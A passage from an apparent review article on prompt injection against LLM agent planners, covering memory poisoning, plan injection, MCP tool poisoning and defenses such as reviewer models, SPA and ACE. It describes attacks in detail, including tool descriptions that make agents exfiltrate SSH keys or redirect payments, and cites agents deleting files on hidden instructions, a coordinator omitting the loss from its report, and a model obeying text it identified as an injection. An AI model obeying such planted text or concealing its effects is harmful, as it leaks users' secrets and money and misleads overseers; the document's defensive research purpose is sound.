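*PlanFlip* compares its own defenses with three simpler ones. A keyword filter looks for known attack phrases, a safety check has the planner's model classify each step as safe or unsafe, and self-critique has that model judge whether its plan fits the goal. The filter caught nothing, which is unsurprising because the injected passages were written to sound routine.

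According to the paper's text, self-critique also caught nothing on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The appendix supports this for GPT-4o, where the detection rate never exceeded 10 percent. For Llama-3.3-70B, it lists detection rates of 100 percent for goal substitution, 85 percent for priority inversion, 40 percent for false facts and 30 percent for role confusion. These figures are rough because each comes from only 20 runs, but they contradict the claim that a model is structurally unable to find fault with its own poisoned plan.

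A reviewer can inherit a planner's mistake by being the same model or by reading the same misleading material. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) draws this distinction for agents that write software and then test it. If an agent misunderstands the specification, its code and tests will agree but both be wrong. Giving the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent does not pick up the misunderstanding, for instance by reading the first agent's code or reasoning. Two copies of one model may still share some errors because they learned from the same data. The paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or whether the models must differ too.

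*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a logged run in which a user asked for Python advice from a local web page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. One agent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, also fetched the page, confirmed its headings and topics, and carried out the same deletion. The coordinating agent accepted both reports and did not mention the missing file in its answer to the user. The verifier used the same model as the first agent and had read the same page, so we can't tell from this run which of the two caused it to follow the instruction.

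### GoalAnchorCheck and CrossAgentConsensus

*PlanFlip*'s first proposed defense, GoalAnchorCheck, uses the planner's own model to score how closely each step matches the user's goal, and flags the plan if the average score falls below 0.4. The second, CrossAgentConsensus, has a model from another family write its own plan for the same goal without the injected text. It flags the original plan if the two plans differ by more than 0.4 on the same scale as StepShift.

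GoalAnchorCheck flagged 84 to 95 percent of attacked GPT-5 runs, depending on the attack, but at most 23 percent of those on Llama-3.3-70B. On GPT-4o it flagged 75 percent of priority inversions and 12 percent of false facts. CrossAgentConsensus did better on the two models with approving critics, flagging 43 to 89 percent of attacked runs on GPT-4o and 80 to 100 percent on Llama-3.3-70B. *PlanFlip* presents this as proof that security requires different models, but the comparison planner had also never seen the attacker's text, which could explain the result. A copy of the original planner that hadn't seen the text would have separated the two explanations, but the study did not test one.

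The DeepSeek-R1 results also cast doubt on what the comparison detects. CrossAgentConsensus flagged 100 percent of attacked R1 runs, although the recorded plans were identical to the clean ones. It must therefore have been reacting to a difference between R1's recorded plans and those of the comparison model. Two models given the same goal will often divide the work into different steps. Running both defenses on clean plans would show how often that alone triggers the alarm, but neither the main paper nor its appendices report a false-alarm rate for either defense. Without it, the high detection rates mean little, since a defense that flagged every plan would score 100 percent.

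The paper also reports that its two defenses together beat the three simpler ones in 15 of 16 comparisons, but its table shows 11 wins, 2 ties and 3 losses. Four of the wins are the R1 results, where there was no changed plan to detect.

A threshold on overall difference is better at catching large changes than small ones that are valuable to an attacker. If the comparison planner produced the clean three-step Acme plan, the poisoned version would differ in only one step, so it would score 0.33 and pass. If the attacker instead left the account number unchanged and added a fourth step that emails them the user's bank statements, the plan would score 0.25. Some enforcement systems instead use a reference plan to decide which individual calls to allow.

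### Reviewers from different companies

If shared errors are the problem, a reviewer from another company should help only to the extent that its errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for company and size. *PlanFlip* cites this paper (under the wrong authors' names) to support its blind-spot theory. The finding also weakens the case for its remedy, because two strong models from rival companies may be less independent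 than they seem.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that they erred independently. To express this as a number of independent judges, the paper uses

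n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Pairing one of the leading models with a smaller open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) brought the correlation down to 0.07. But the open-weight models were right only about two thirds of the time, so the gain in independence came with a much weaker reviewer.

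Neither study involved an attacker, and text written to deceive may fool different models together more often or less often than a hard question does. In the public competition described earlier (He and Zharmagambetov), attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. This suggests that an attacker who can fool a strong planner has a fair chance of fooling another company's reviewer, provided the reviewer reads the same text.

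*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), a follow-up to *PlanFlip* by the same author, tests reviewers directly on newer models. Wang wrote a malicious step straight into the agent's plan and put it back after every revision. The planner had no chance to reject the step, so the experiment tests only the review. It also uses a more conventional measure, in which an attack succeeds if two judge models agree that the final plan achieves the attacker's goal, and a halted run counts as a failed attack.

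Whether the software stopped when the reviewer objected had the largest effect. By default, the agent frameworks Wang examined record the reviewer's warning and continue. Across a pool of commercial and open-weight models, 48.3 percent of attacks succeeded when the run continued, and 10.8 percent when a warning stopped it. On the five commercial models in the main test, the rate with stopping was 2 percent or less. The reviewer in those runs was the same model as the planner, so the follow-up contradicts the earlier paper's claim that self-review is blind. Stopping on a warning also halted 4 of 250 clean runs (1.6 percent). It did not help when the software could not find a clear verdict in the review. Grok-4 often gave no clear verdict on tasks from AgentDojo, and 47.3 percent of attacks on it still succeeded.

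A smaller experiment compared four defenses on GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with warnings stopping the run in each case.

| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Compare with a clean plan, plus self-review | 1.1% |
| Self-review | 4.5% |
| Discard a flagged plan and start again | 5.3% |
| Review by another company's model | 10.3% |

The results for each model suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 may just have been a poor reviewer in this setup. This is a simpler explanation than Wang's, which is that companies train their models for safety in similar ways and so give them similar blind spots. When the reviewer came from another company, attacks succeeded 33.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.5, which Opus reviewed, and never on either Claude model, which GPT-5.5 reviewed. Opus was also the weakest at reviewing its own plans, missing 14.8 percent of attacks, while GPT-5.5 missed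 none when reviewing its own. The explanation is tentative because each pairing of model and defense had fewer than 30 runs on average.

Comparing the plan with a clean plan worked best here, with no mention of a second company's model. This suggests that keeping the attacker's text out of the comparison matters more than changing the model. The comparison is still not robust, because an attacker who could generate eight versions of each attack got past it 55 to 61 percent of the time.

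### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

*PlanFlip* argues that "capability amplifies vulnerability" because stronger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Its evidence is mostly GPT-5's score of 68 percent. The paper does not rank its nine models by capability or test for a correlation, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong model for its time, scored zero.

The way attack success is measured favors the conclusion, because an attack "succeeds" when the critic flags it, and the critic is the same model as the planner. A model that is good at noticing bad plans therefore gets a high attack success rate. StepShift doesn't depend on the critic, and the models rank quite differently on it. Attacks raised GPT-5's StepShift by 0.20 over its ordinary variation, compared with 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for Llama-4-Maverick.

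Studies of prompt injection more broadly give mixed results on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort documents by relevance and found that larger versions were usually easier to hijack. The trend was steady in Google's Gemma-3 family but erratic in Alibaba's Qwen3. Wang's follow-up points the other way for one pair of models. When warnings were only logged, attacks succeeded 58.0 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 38.7 percent on the newer GPT-5.5. From their competition, He and Zharmagambetov concluded that a model's family and training methods matter more than its capability, which seems the better reading of these results.

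### How much an early injection achieves

The success of an attack on the planner depends heavily on the attacker's access. Wang compares the 48.3 percent success rate for steps written into the plan with 1.8 percent for instructions placed in tool results, and calls planning the main weak point. But the first attacker could edit the plan directly, while the second had to get the model to change it. For an attacker who can only write emails or web pages, the 1.8 percent figure is the relevant one, although it comes from 110 runs with four fixed message formats. Goal substitution, the attack that drew the most objections from GPT-5's critic in *PlanFlip*, succeeded only 4.2 percent of the time in the follow-up, even when written into the plan.

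*Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of timing most clearly. The agents in the study assessed material such as loan applications and product descriptions, and revised their plans as they gathered evidence. The attacker wrote the material, and an attack succeeded if the agent's final decision was the one the attacker wanted. The decisions were mostly recommendations, not payments or deletions, but the attacker used only text.

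With GPT-5.1, attacks succeeded 43.5 percent of the time when the agent read the injected text before planning, 38.7 percent when it read the text after the first round of feedback, and 29.9 percent after the third. The first round of feedback corrected 46 percent of misled plans, the second corrected 13 percent of those that remained, and the third 7 percent. Plans still misled after one round are presumably harder to correct, so Zang and colleagues also forced the agent to keep the attacker's direction through a chosen round. Doing this in the first round raised the final attack success rate by 29.9 points, compared with 3.8 in the third.

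This happens partly because the agent keeps rereading its own earlier plans. When the researchers replaced the passages in its history that favored the attacker with neutral ones, the attack success rate dropped from 43.5 to 27.2 percent. Subtle bias also lasted longer than blatant bias. Attacks succeeded 45.1 percent of the time when the first plan leaned mildly toward the attacker, compared with 37.4 percent when it openly disregarded contrary evidence.

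Access to facts that contradicted the attacker made the largest difference to attack success. The tools in every task could provide such facts, but the agents did not always look them up. Attacks succeeded 58.8 percent of the time when the agent received none of these facts, 43.5 percent when it received only those it retrieved itself, and 18.3 percent when the researchers supplied all of them. An agent that commits to a plan at the start cannot use facts it retrieves later to correct that plan.

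## Poisoned memory and stored plans

An attacker's text can reach the planner long after the agent first read it. Many agents save notes about what they have seen and done, and load them when they plan later tasks. If the notes do not record where each item came from, the agent later treats a sentence from a stranger's email as its own knowledge. The same can happen to a plan that an agent stores between steps or reuses for later tasks.

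### How saved text loses its origin

A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so an agent that needs to remember must use storage outside the model. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses two functions to describe how an agent reads and updates this memory. Before session t, the system retrieves whatever seems relevant to the user's request xₜ, written cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ), and adds it to the context. After the session, it updates its memory from the session's record τₜ, so that Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ). That record includes tool results, along with any text an attacker wrote in them.

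In their example, an email falsely states that the user prefers to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the statement as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice.

When an agent updates its memory, it usually loses track of where the text came from. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways text gets into memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, summarize a long history to free up space, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Summarization prompts typically lack an instruction to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and the system usually stores entries without checking them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how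 a poisoned entry can have no effect until the user makes a request similar to the one the attacker had in mind, such as scheduling a meeting.

Reusable procedures are stored plans. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, writes up completed tasks as "skills" and follows them when it gets a similar task. If an attacker added a step to the original task, the skill may include it. HERMES also revises its skills after using them and treats steps that ran without errors as validated, so later versions can depend on the attacker's step.

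OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps a checklist for periodic background work in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw puts this file and a file of long-term memories into the model's context on every turn. The agent can edit its own persistent files, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that an attacker who influences one edit therefore influences later sessions. A timer can also start work on the checklist without a new message from the user, so there is no new request to compare the agent's actions with.

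### Plan injection in web agents

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, introduced the term plan injection for altering an agent's stored plan, and gave the first demonstration of it. They tested two open-source browser agents, Agent-E and Browser-use. Agent-E has a planner that divides the request into subtasks and a separate component that carries them out. After each subtask, the planner compares progress with the plan and adjusts the plan if necessary. Browser-use has a single controller, with no separate planner, that picks each step based on the user's goal and a stored history of the run.

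The attacker adds text to the plan in Agent-E or to the history in Browser-use, but cannot change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. The study compares three kinds of injection:

- A non-contextual injection adds a step that has nothing to do with the task, such as sending the user's address to a website during a recipe search.
- A task-aligned injection fits the attacker's aim to the subject, for example by recommending a particular delivery app for the recipe's ingredients.
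- A context-chained injection links the request to the attacker's aim through plausible steps. The agent looks for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, looks up the user's address to find the closest one, and then sends the address to the attacker's site.

The first experiment tested Agent-E on four kinds of attack, with 15 samples of each and five runs per sample. Task-aligned injections succeeded 94.7 percent of the time when the user asked for an opinion and 18.7 percent when the question had a factual answer. One led the agent to name Rebecca Black's song "Friday" as the most influential tech product. The gap between opinion and factual questions fits the finding by Zang and colleagues that contradicting facts do the most to correct a misled agent, since an opinion question offers few such facts. Attempts to extract private data never succeeded with unrelated steps, but succeeded 35.6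 percent of the time with task-aligned steps and 53.3 percent with chained ones.

The second experiment used 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that runs on real websites. The attacker always tried to obtain the user's name, date of birth and address, and a language model tailored each injection to what the agent had done so far. Without defenses, both plan injection and ordinary prompt injection succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Patlan and colleagues then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and wrapped retrieved web content in tags that marked it as data. In Agent-E, these defenses made prompt injection succeed far less often, but chained injections into the plan still succeeded 46 percent of the time. In Browser-use, chained injections into the history succeeded 63 percent of the time.

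The tags probably explain part of that difference, because they covered web content but not the stored plan. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are also old by now, but the results still show what a planner tends to accept. Agent-E's planner rejected steps unrelated to the request and often kept steps that came with a reason.

Agent-E had no monitor. A monitor would have allowed any step injected before the plan was approved, but it could have protected the plan from later changes, for instance by storing the approved version where only the monitor can write.

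### Write access, and poisoning without it

Patlan and colleagues call their attack the "weakest form of context manipulation" because the attacker can change only one part of the context. That change could still be hard to make, because Agent-E makes a new plan for each session and the attacker would have to edit it during the run. Patlan and colleagues suggest several ways to gain access, including unprotected storage on the user's device, third-party cloud storage and compromised browser extensions. They also cite a publicly accessible DeepSeek database that exposed users' chats.

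A related paper by some of the same researchers, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues), states that direct write access requires a more powerful attacker than the one it studies. The paper concentrates on indirect memory injection, in which the agent itself saves the attacker's text.

Their demonstration used ElizaOS, a framework for cryptocurrency agents that kept one history for all users and platforms. An attacker posted a message on Discord that imitated log entries in which an administrator ordered the agent to send all transfers to the attacker's account and the agent agreed. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. ElizaOS answered the question and stored the whole message. When someone later requested a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's account on a test network.

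In their benchmark, the same malicious text succeeded 55.1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it appeared as memory, and almost never when it appeared in a tool result. The researchers attribute this to false memories looking like instructions the agent has already accepted. But the benchmark put the false history straight into the context, so the 55.1 percent figure doesn't account for cases where a real agent would fail to save or retrieve it.

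No one seems to have directly replicated plan injection on newer models, but later studies have poisoned memory through ordinary content. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, consider shared memory unrealistic, since most users have their own. In their scenario, a seller hides instructions on a product page, and the user's agent saves them in its record of a shopping trip. Days later, the user asks for game recommendations from Reddit. The agent retrieves the shopping record and posts a favorable review of the seller's product. Limiting the agent to the current task's website would not prevent this, because the second task requires access to Reddit.

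Across about 280 pairs of tasks, the highest attack success rates were 32.5 percent for GPT-5-mini and 23.4 percent for GPT-5.2. Both come from runs in which the researchers made the browser malfunction and the injected text told the agent what to do if it was struggling. With a working browser, the same text succeeded 3.6 percent of the time on GPT-5-mini and 6.4 percent on GPT-5.2. The agents were also allowed more than twice as many steps in the malfunctioning runs, which gave the attack more chances. However, a fake system message succeeded 22.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 even with a working browser. As in the ElizaOS benchmark, the researchers supplied the poisoned records themselves.

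Yang and colleagues tested the whole path from tool result to later action, using an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna. They added malicious text to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Each task started with a fresh context, so the text could return only through memory. The table shows results for five memory systems. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task, first with the original text and then with text that another model had optimized for that memory system.

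| Memory system | Saved the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Runs affected | Runs affected, optimized text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

The rates per task are lower, at 8 to 21 percent of later tasks before optimization, because a run counts as affected if even one of its tasks is. Mem0 saved the text less often, possibly because it has a model extract facts from each session instead of keeping the full record. The text also spread, because when an agent acted on it, the system could save that action as a new memory. Deleting the original entry therefore might not remove the poison. Filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand weakened the attack in all five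 systems. The attack then affected no runs with Letta, but still affected 45.2 percent of runs with Memora.

How freely an agent saves and loads memories also affects how often these attacks succeed. Dash and colleagues report an "attack success rate" of 34.3 percent for OpenClaw and 66.7 percent for HERMES, but this measures only how often the agent saved the malicious text. The saved text influenced a later session 17.4 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 64.7 percent in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results shows both steps succeeding in about 5 percent of attempts on OpenClaw and 43 percent on HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its memory automatically at the start of each session.

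Detectors built for prompt injection miss many of these attacks. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84.4 percent of texts with obvious signs of an attack, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 42.5 percent of texts that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. One of their examples is a network guide that describes re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain address as standard procedure. Whether the guide is malicious depends on who wrote it, and memory systems tend to discard that information.

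### SPA: storing results with their labels

SPA, Girrens and Wang's proposed system, keeps that information and lets later planners reuse saved results without reading them. It addresses delayed forms of the control-flow and data-flow attacks described earlier. In a delayed planning attack, stored text reaches a later planner and changes its plan. In a delayed execution attack, the plan is sound, but the executor passes a sensitive tool a stored value that came from the attacker.

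Both can happen in Girrens and Wang's two-day version of the Acme example. On Monday, a user asks the agent to find an Acme invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction. Either can take effect on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA handles each request in five steps:

1. The planner receives the request, a record of earlier requests, the list of tools and a short description of each stored result. It writes a complete plan in a single call.
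2. Software works out which data each step of the plan could depend on, before any tool runs.
3. If a step would violate the security policy, SPA rejects the plan and the request fails. The planner never sees the rejection and cannot try again, so an attacker cannot use failures to steer it toward a different plan.
4. An interpreter runs the approved plan exactly as written. Where the plan requires someone to interpret untrusted text, a quarantined model does so.
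5. SPA stores each result with its security label and a description for later planners.

A label has two parts, confidentiality (C) and integrity (I), which is how far the system trusts the data's source. Data from a source s may flow to a destination d, such as a tool, only if

C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

where ⊑ means "is no higher than". The first condition keeps secrets away from destinations that lack clearance for them. The second keeps untrusted data out of actions that require trusted input. When a value depends on several sources, SPA gives it a label at least as confidential as any of them and no more trusted than any of them. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore still untrusted, whereas an ordinary memory system might save it as a fact. The rule also covers decisions. If the content of an email determines whether a payment runs, SPA treats the payment as dependent on the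 email.

On Tuesday, the planner can write a plan that retrieves the invoice and pays it, but the invoice still has the label it was given on Monday. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan. It would also reject a plan to pay a genuine invoice from the same source, because the label records where the account number came from, not whether it is correct.

### What SPA's tests show

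AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it cannot test attacks that depend on memory. Girrens and Wang therefore built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests that build on one another. In one task, the user first asks about a networking event in the calendar and then asks for the invitees' email addresses. The injected text is present from the start, and the agent keeps its stored results until the last request.

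The tests used GPT-5.4-nano, with 949 attacked runs for each setup.

| Benchmark | Labels enforced | Later planners see | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | No stored results (single request) | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | Yes | No stored results (single request) | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | No | Full stored results | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | No | Descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
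| AgentDojo-MQ | Yes | Descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On AgentDojo, enforcing the labels prevented three unauthorized transfers and one password change, all on the same banking task. It also lowered utility by 24 points, mostly because many legitimate tasks pass information from an email or web page to a tool that requires trusted input. SPA rejected the plan in about 53 percent of runs. The remaining 0.2 percent on AgentDojo-MQ is two runs in which SPA rejected the plan and the user's task failed, so the benchmark may have miscounted them.

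Few attacks succeeded even without the labels. Planning before reading any tool results should account for some of that, but the paper gives no results for an undefended agent, so it is unclear how many of these attacks would have worked against one.

The results provide even less evidence about memory. Showing stored results to later planners raised the attack success rate only from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, an increase of about three runs, which suggests that hiding them prevented few attacks in this test. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed poisoning because it was not designed to lie dormant in memory. The optimized texts from *MemoryDojo* would be a harder test. For now, the case for hiding stored results is based mainly on the design, because a planner cannot follow text it never receives.

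Hiding the results lowered utility by only 3.4 points, compared with 27.2 for enforcing the labels. When an earlier request had stored a result that a later request needed, the planner retrieved it 95.4 percent of the time without label enforcement and 89.9 percent with it.

### Whether the descriptions can carry an attacker's influence

Later planners read four things about a stored result: its schema (the names and types of its fields), a note on why the planner took the step, a note on what the result represents, and which request produced it. The planner writes both notes before any tool runs, so the text of Monday's invoice cannot affect them.

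The author of a tool has more influence. In SPA's standard mode, the planner reads the descriptions and schemas of the installed tools, so a malicious description could shape the notes the planner writes on Monday. SPA also stores a schema with each result, and a tool can supply the schema for its own output. Tuesday's planner would then read the attacker's wording as part of a trusted description. An optional mode hides the installed tools' descriptions from the planner, but SPA completes far fewer tasks in that mode.

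An attacker who controls only content can still affect whether a description exists. If a tool returns malformed data, the request fails and SPA stores no results from it. The next planner may then fetch the information again instead of reusing it. The attacker therefore has some influence over the plan's steps but cannot add text.

An untrusted value can also lose its label when the user copies it into a new request. SPA trusts constants in a plan as much as the user's request, because the planner works only from input that SPA considers trusted. If Monday's answer displays the attacker's account number and the user copies it into Tuesday's request, SPA treats the number as coming from the user and no longer connects it to the invoice. A deployer could have SPA redact untrusted values from its answers, but then the agent could not tell users what their emails say.

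## Malicious tool descriptions

A planner can receive text written by an attacker even if it never processes an email, a web page or a stored result. Its context includes the names, descriptions and schemas of the available tools before the agent reads any data, because it needs them to choose tools and arguments. A third party that supplies a tool also writes its description.

### Tool poisoning in the Model Context Protocol

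The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is the common standard for connecting tools to models. A developer offers tools on an MCP server, and the agent's software requests a list of them. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that the protocol sets no limits on the length or content of a description, and that agent frameworks copy it word for word into the model's context.

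*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, introduced the term tool poisoning for attacks that hide instructions in these descriptions. Its first example was a tool called `add`, which adds two numbers but also takes a text argument called `sidenote`. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH key (a login credential) and a configuration file, pass both as the side note, and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The coding agent Cursor followed these instructions. It showed the user a confirmation dialog, but the dialog did not display the full arguments, so the user could not see the key.

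The second experiment is more relevant to planning. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another version of `add`. The malicious tool's description claimed that the email tool had to send every message to a certain address to prevent technical problems. Cursor then sent the user's emails to that address even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this attack shadowing, and it works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool.

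In the Acme example, suppose the user has installed a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to send all payments to Acme to account 9082 from now on. The planner writes 9082 into the transfer step, and the monitor allows the payment. The plan never calls the converter, so a reviewer who checks the plan's tools would find only trusted ones.

Approving a tool at installation is not enough, because the server can send a different description later. Invariant Labs recommends that the agent's software store a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the approved description and compare the current description against it before each use. This check detects later changes but not a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

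### How often poisoned descriptions work

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of attacks through malicious tool descriptions. They added poisoned tools to the toolsets of 45 real MCP servers and gave agents ordinary requests. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8 percent of the time on o1-mini, the most vulnerable model.

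The most effective attacks changed an argument in a call the user had asked for. They succeeded 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.7 percent for descriptions that demanded an extra call before a routine action. An altered argument is also harder to spot when reviewing a plan, because the plan still has the expected tools in the expected order.

A malicious description's wording also affects whether it works. *MCPTox* took instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. These instructions almost never worked on Qwen3-8b, the only model tested this way. Besides the instruction itself, the effective descriptions stated when to act and gave a plausible reason.

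Those models are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios, 26 of them in tool descriptions, on 18 models and 12 software setups. Attacks succeeded 22.9 percent of the time overall, ranging from 0.4 percent on Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent on Amazon Nova Pro. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 12.4 percent. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still obeyed it.

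Success here mostly means that the agent issued a call containing the attacker's address or a planted secret. The attacker's server received a request in about 8 percent of the tests and the secret in about 3 percent. A real attacker might do better than these figures indicate, because in half of the successful attacks the agent called a tool on the malicious server, and in this test those tools only recorded the call.

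None of the frameworks checked descriptions for malicious content, and nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates within three percentage points of one another, so resistance came mostly from the models. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 percent, because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one. A simple pattern scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios but also flagged 7.2 percent of harmless descriptions. The attack texts were fixed in advance, so the low rates may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the model.

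Both studies tested agents without a monitor that checks tool calls against a plan. A planner also reads tool descriptions, so malicious instructions in them could enter its plan, but neither study shows how often that would happen.

### The attacks on IsolateGPT

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) proposes a planner that never reads the descriptions of installed tools. The researchers first broke an earlier defense, IsolateGPT, which runs each tool in its own isolated environment. IsolateGPT's planner reads the user's request and all the tool descriptions, then picks the relevant tools, and the system may call only those. A second model, the execution manager, reads each result and decides which tool to call next.

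In the demonstrations, a user wants to know the fare for a trip and has two fare calculators installed, a legitimate one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide.

- In *Planner Manipulation*, QuickRide's description tells the planner to leave MetroHail out. The user sees only QuickRide's fare.
- In *Execution Flow Disruption*, QuickRide returns a warning that all fare calculators are being used to distribute drugs. The execution manager stops before it calls MetroHail and reports a technical error.
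- In *Execution Manager Hijack*, QuickRide's result tells the execution manager to report an inflated fare for MetroHail.

Of the three attacks, only Planner Manipulation targets the plan. IsolateGPT's own restriction then harms the user, because it prevents the system from calling the legitimate tool. All three attacks worked on IsolateGPT's public code, but the paper presents them as case studies and gives no success rates.

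### How ACE plans without knowing the tools

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. Suppose a user asks it to load a file and summarize the contents.

1. **Abstract planning.** A model reads the request and invents the tools that the task would need, here a `DocumentLoader` and a `TextSummarizer`. Each gets a name, a description, and types for its inputs and outputs. The model then writes a program that calls them, in a restricted form of Python that software can analyze. It does not know which tools the user has installed.
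2. **Concrete planning.** Software compares the invented descriptions with those of the installed tools and discards poor matches. For each remaining pair, a model decides whether the installed tool can do the invented tool's job, and writes code to translate between their inputs and outputs. It judges each pair separately, so QuickRide's description cannot persuade it to reject MetroHail.
3. **Static checking.** Before any tool runs, software works out which data could reach which tool and rejects any plan that would break the security policy.
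4. **Execution.** Each tool runs in a separate container with only the data and permissions it needs. Its results go into the program as values of a fixed type, and no model reads them to decide what happens next.

For the static check, the user labels the request by sensitivity and each tool has a clearance. A tool f may receive inputs with labels x₁, …, xₙ only if

x₁ ⊔ … ⊔ xₙ ⊑ clearance(f)

where ⊔ combines labels into one at least as restrictive as each of them, and ⊑ again means "is no higher than". For example, ACE rejects a plan that loads bank details and passes them to an email tool with clearance only for personal data. The check also covers indirect leaks, such as a condition that reveals part of a secret by choosing between two actions. Li and colleagues do not offer a formal guarantee of privacy, because Python's behavior is too complex for them to prove one.

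### What ACE's tests cover

| Test | Location of the attack | Security result | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Tool results | No attacker's tool ran in 1,054 cases | 60–85%, depending on the models |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results | An attacker's tool ran in 3 of 2,000 trials | At least 86% |
| The three IsolateGPT attacks | One description, two tool results | All three failed | Not measured |

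Utility in the two benchmarks means that ACE ran a suitable tool. The tools are simple simulations, and the tests don't check whether their output was correct. On a LangChain benchmark that checks final results, ACE completed 80 to 100 percent of tasks in each suite with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The two security benchmarks barely test what is new in ACE. Both place their attacks in tool results, which arrive after ACE has fixed its plan. Other designs that plan first and keep tool results away from the planner should also do well on these benchmarks, even if their planners read tool descriptions. The only evidence that ACE resists malicious descriptions is one case study, Planner Manipulation. Running ACE on the poisoned tools from *MCPTox* would test this more directly.

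### What a malicious tool can gain during matching

ACE still has to read tool descriptions when it matches invented tools to installed ones, and the three exceptions in Agent Security Bench show how this can go wrong. In one, the user asked for an evaluation of investing in a new sector. ACE invented a tool called `MarketDataAnalysis` and matched it to the attacker's `MarketAnalysisTool`, which was described as providing insights from trading data. Li and colleagues do not count these cases as security violations because the tools suited the tasks. But a suitable description is no evidence that the tool does only what is described when it runs.

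Attackers can write tool descriptions that make a match more likely. In *A2M*, Gao (2026) tuned the descriptions of malicious tools until agents chose them. Agents running on GLM-4.6 called the malicious tools 93.6 percent of the time, and agents running on four other models did so 63.6 percent of the time without further tuning. These were ordinary MCP agents, so the figures don't apply directly to ACE. However, ACE's first filter also compares descriptions by similarity, and an attacker can easily guess that many tasks will need a tool such as an email sender. Hidden instructions might also cause the matching model to accept a tool that doesn't fit. ACE's tests don't include either attack.

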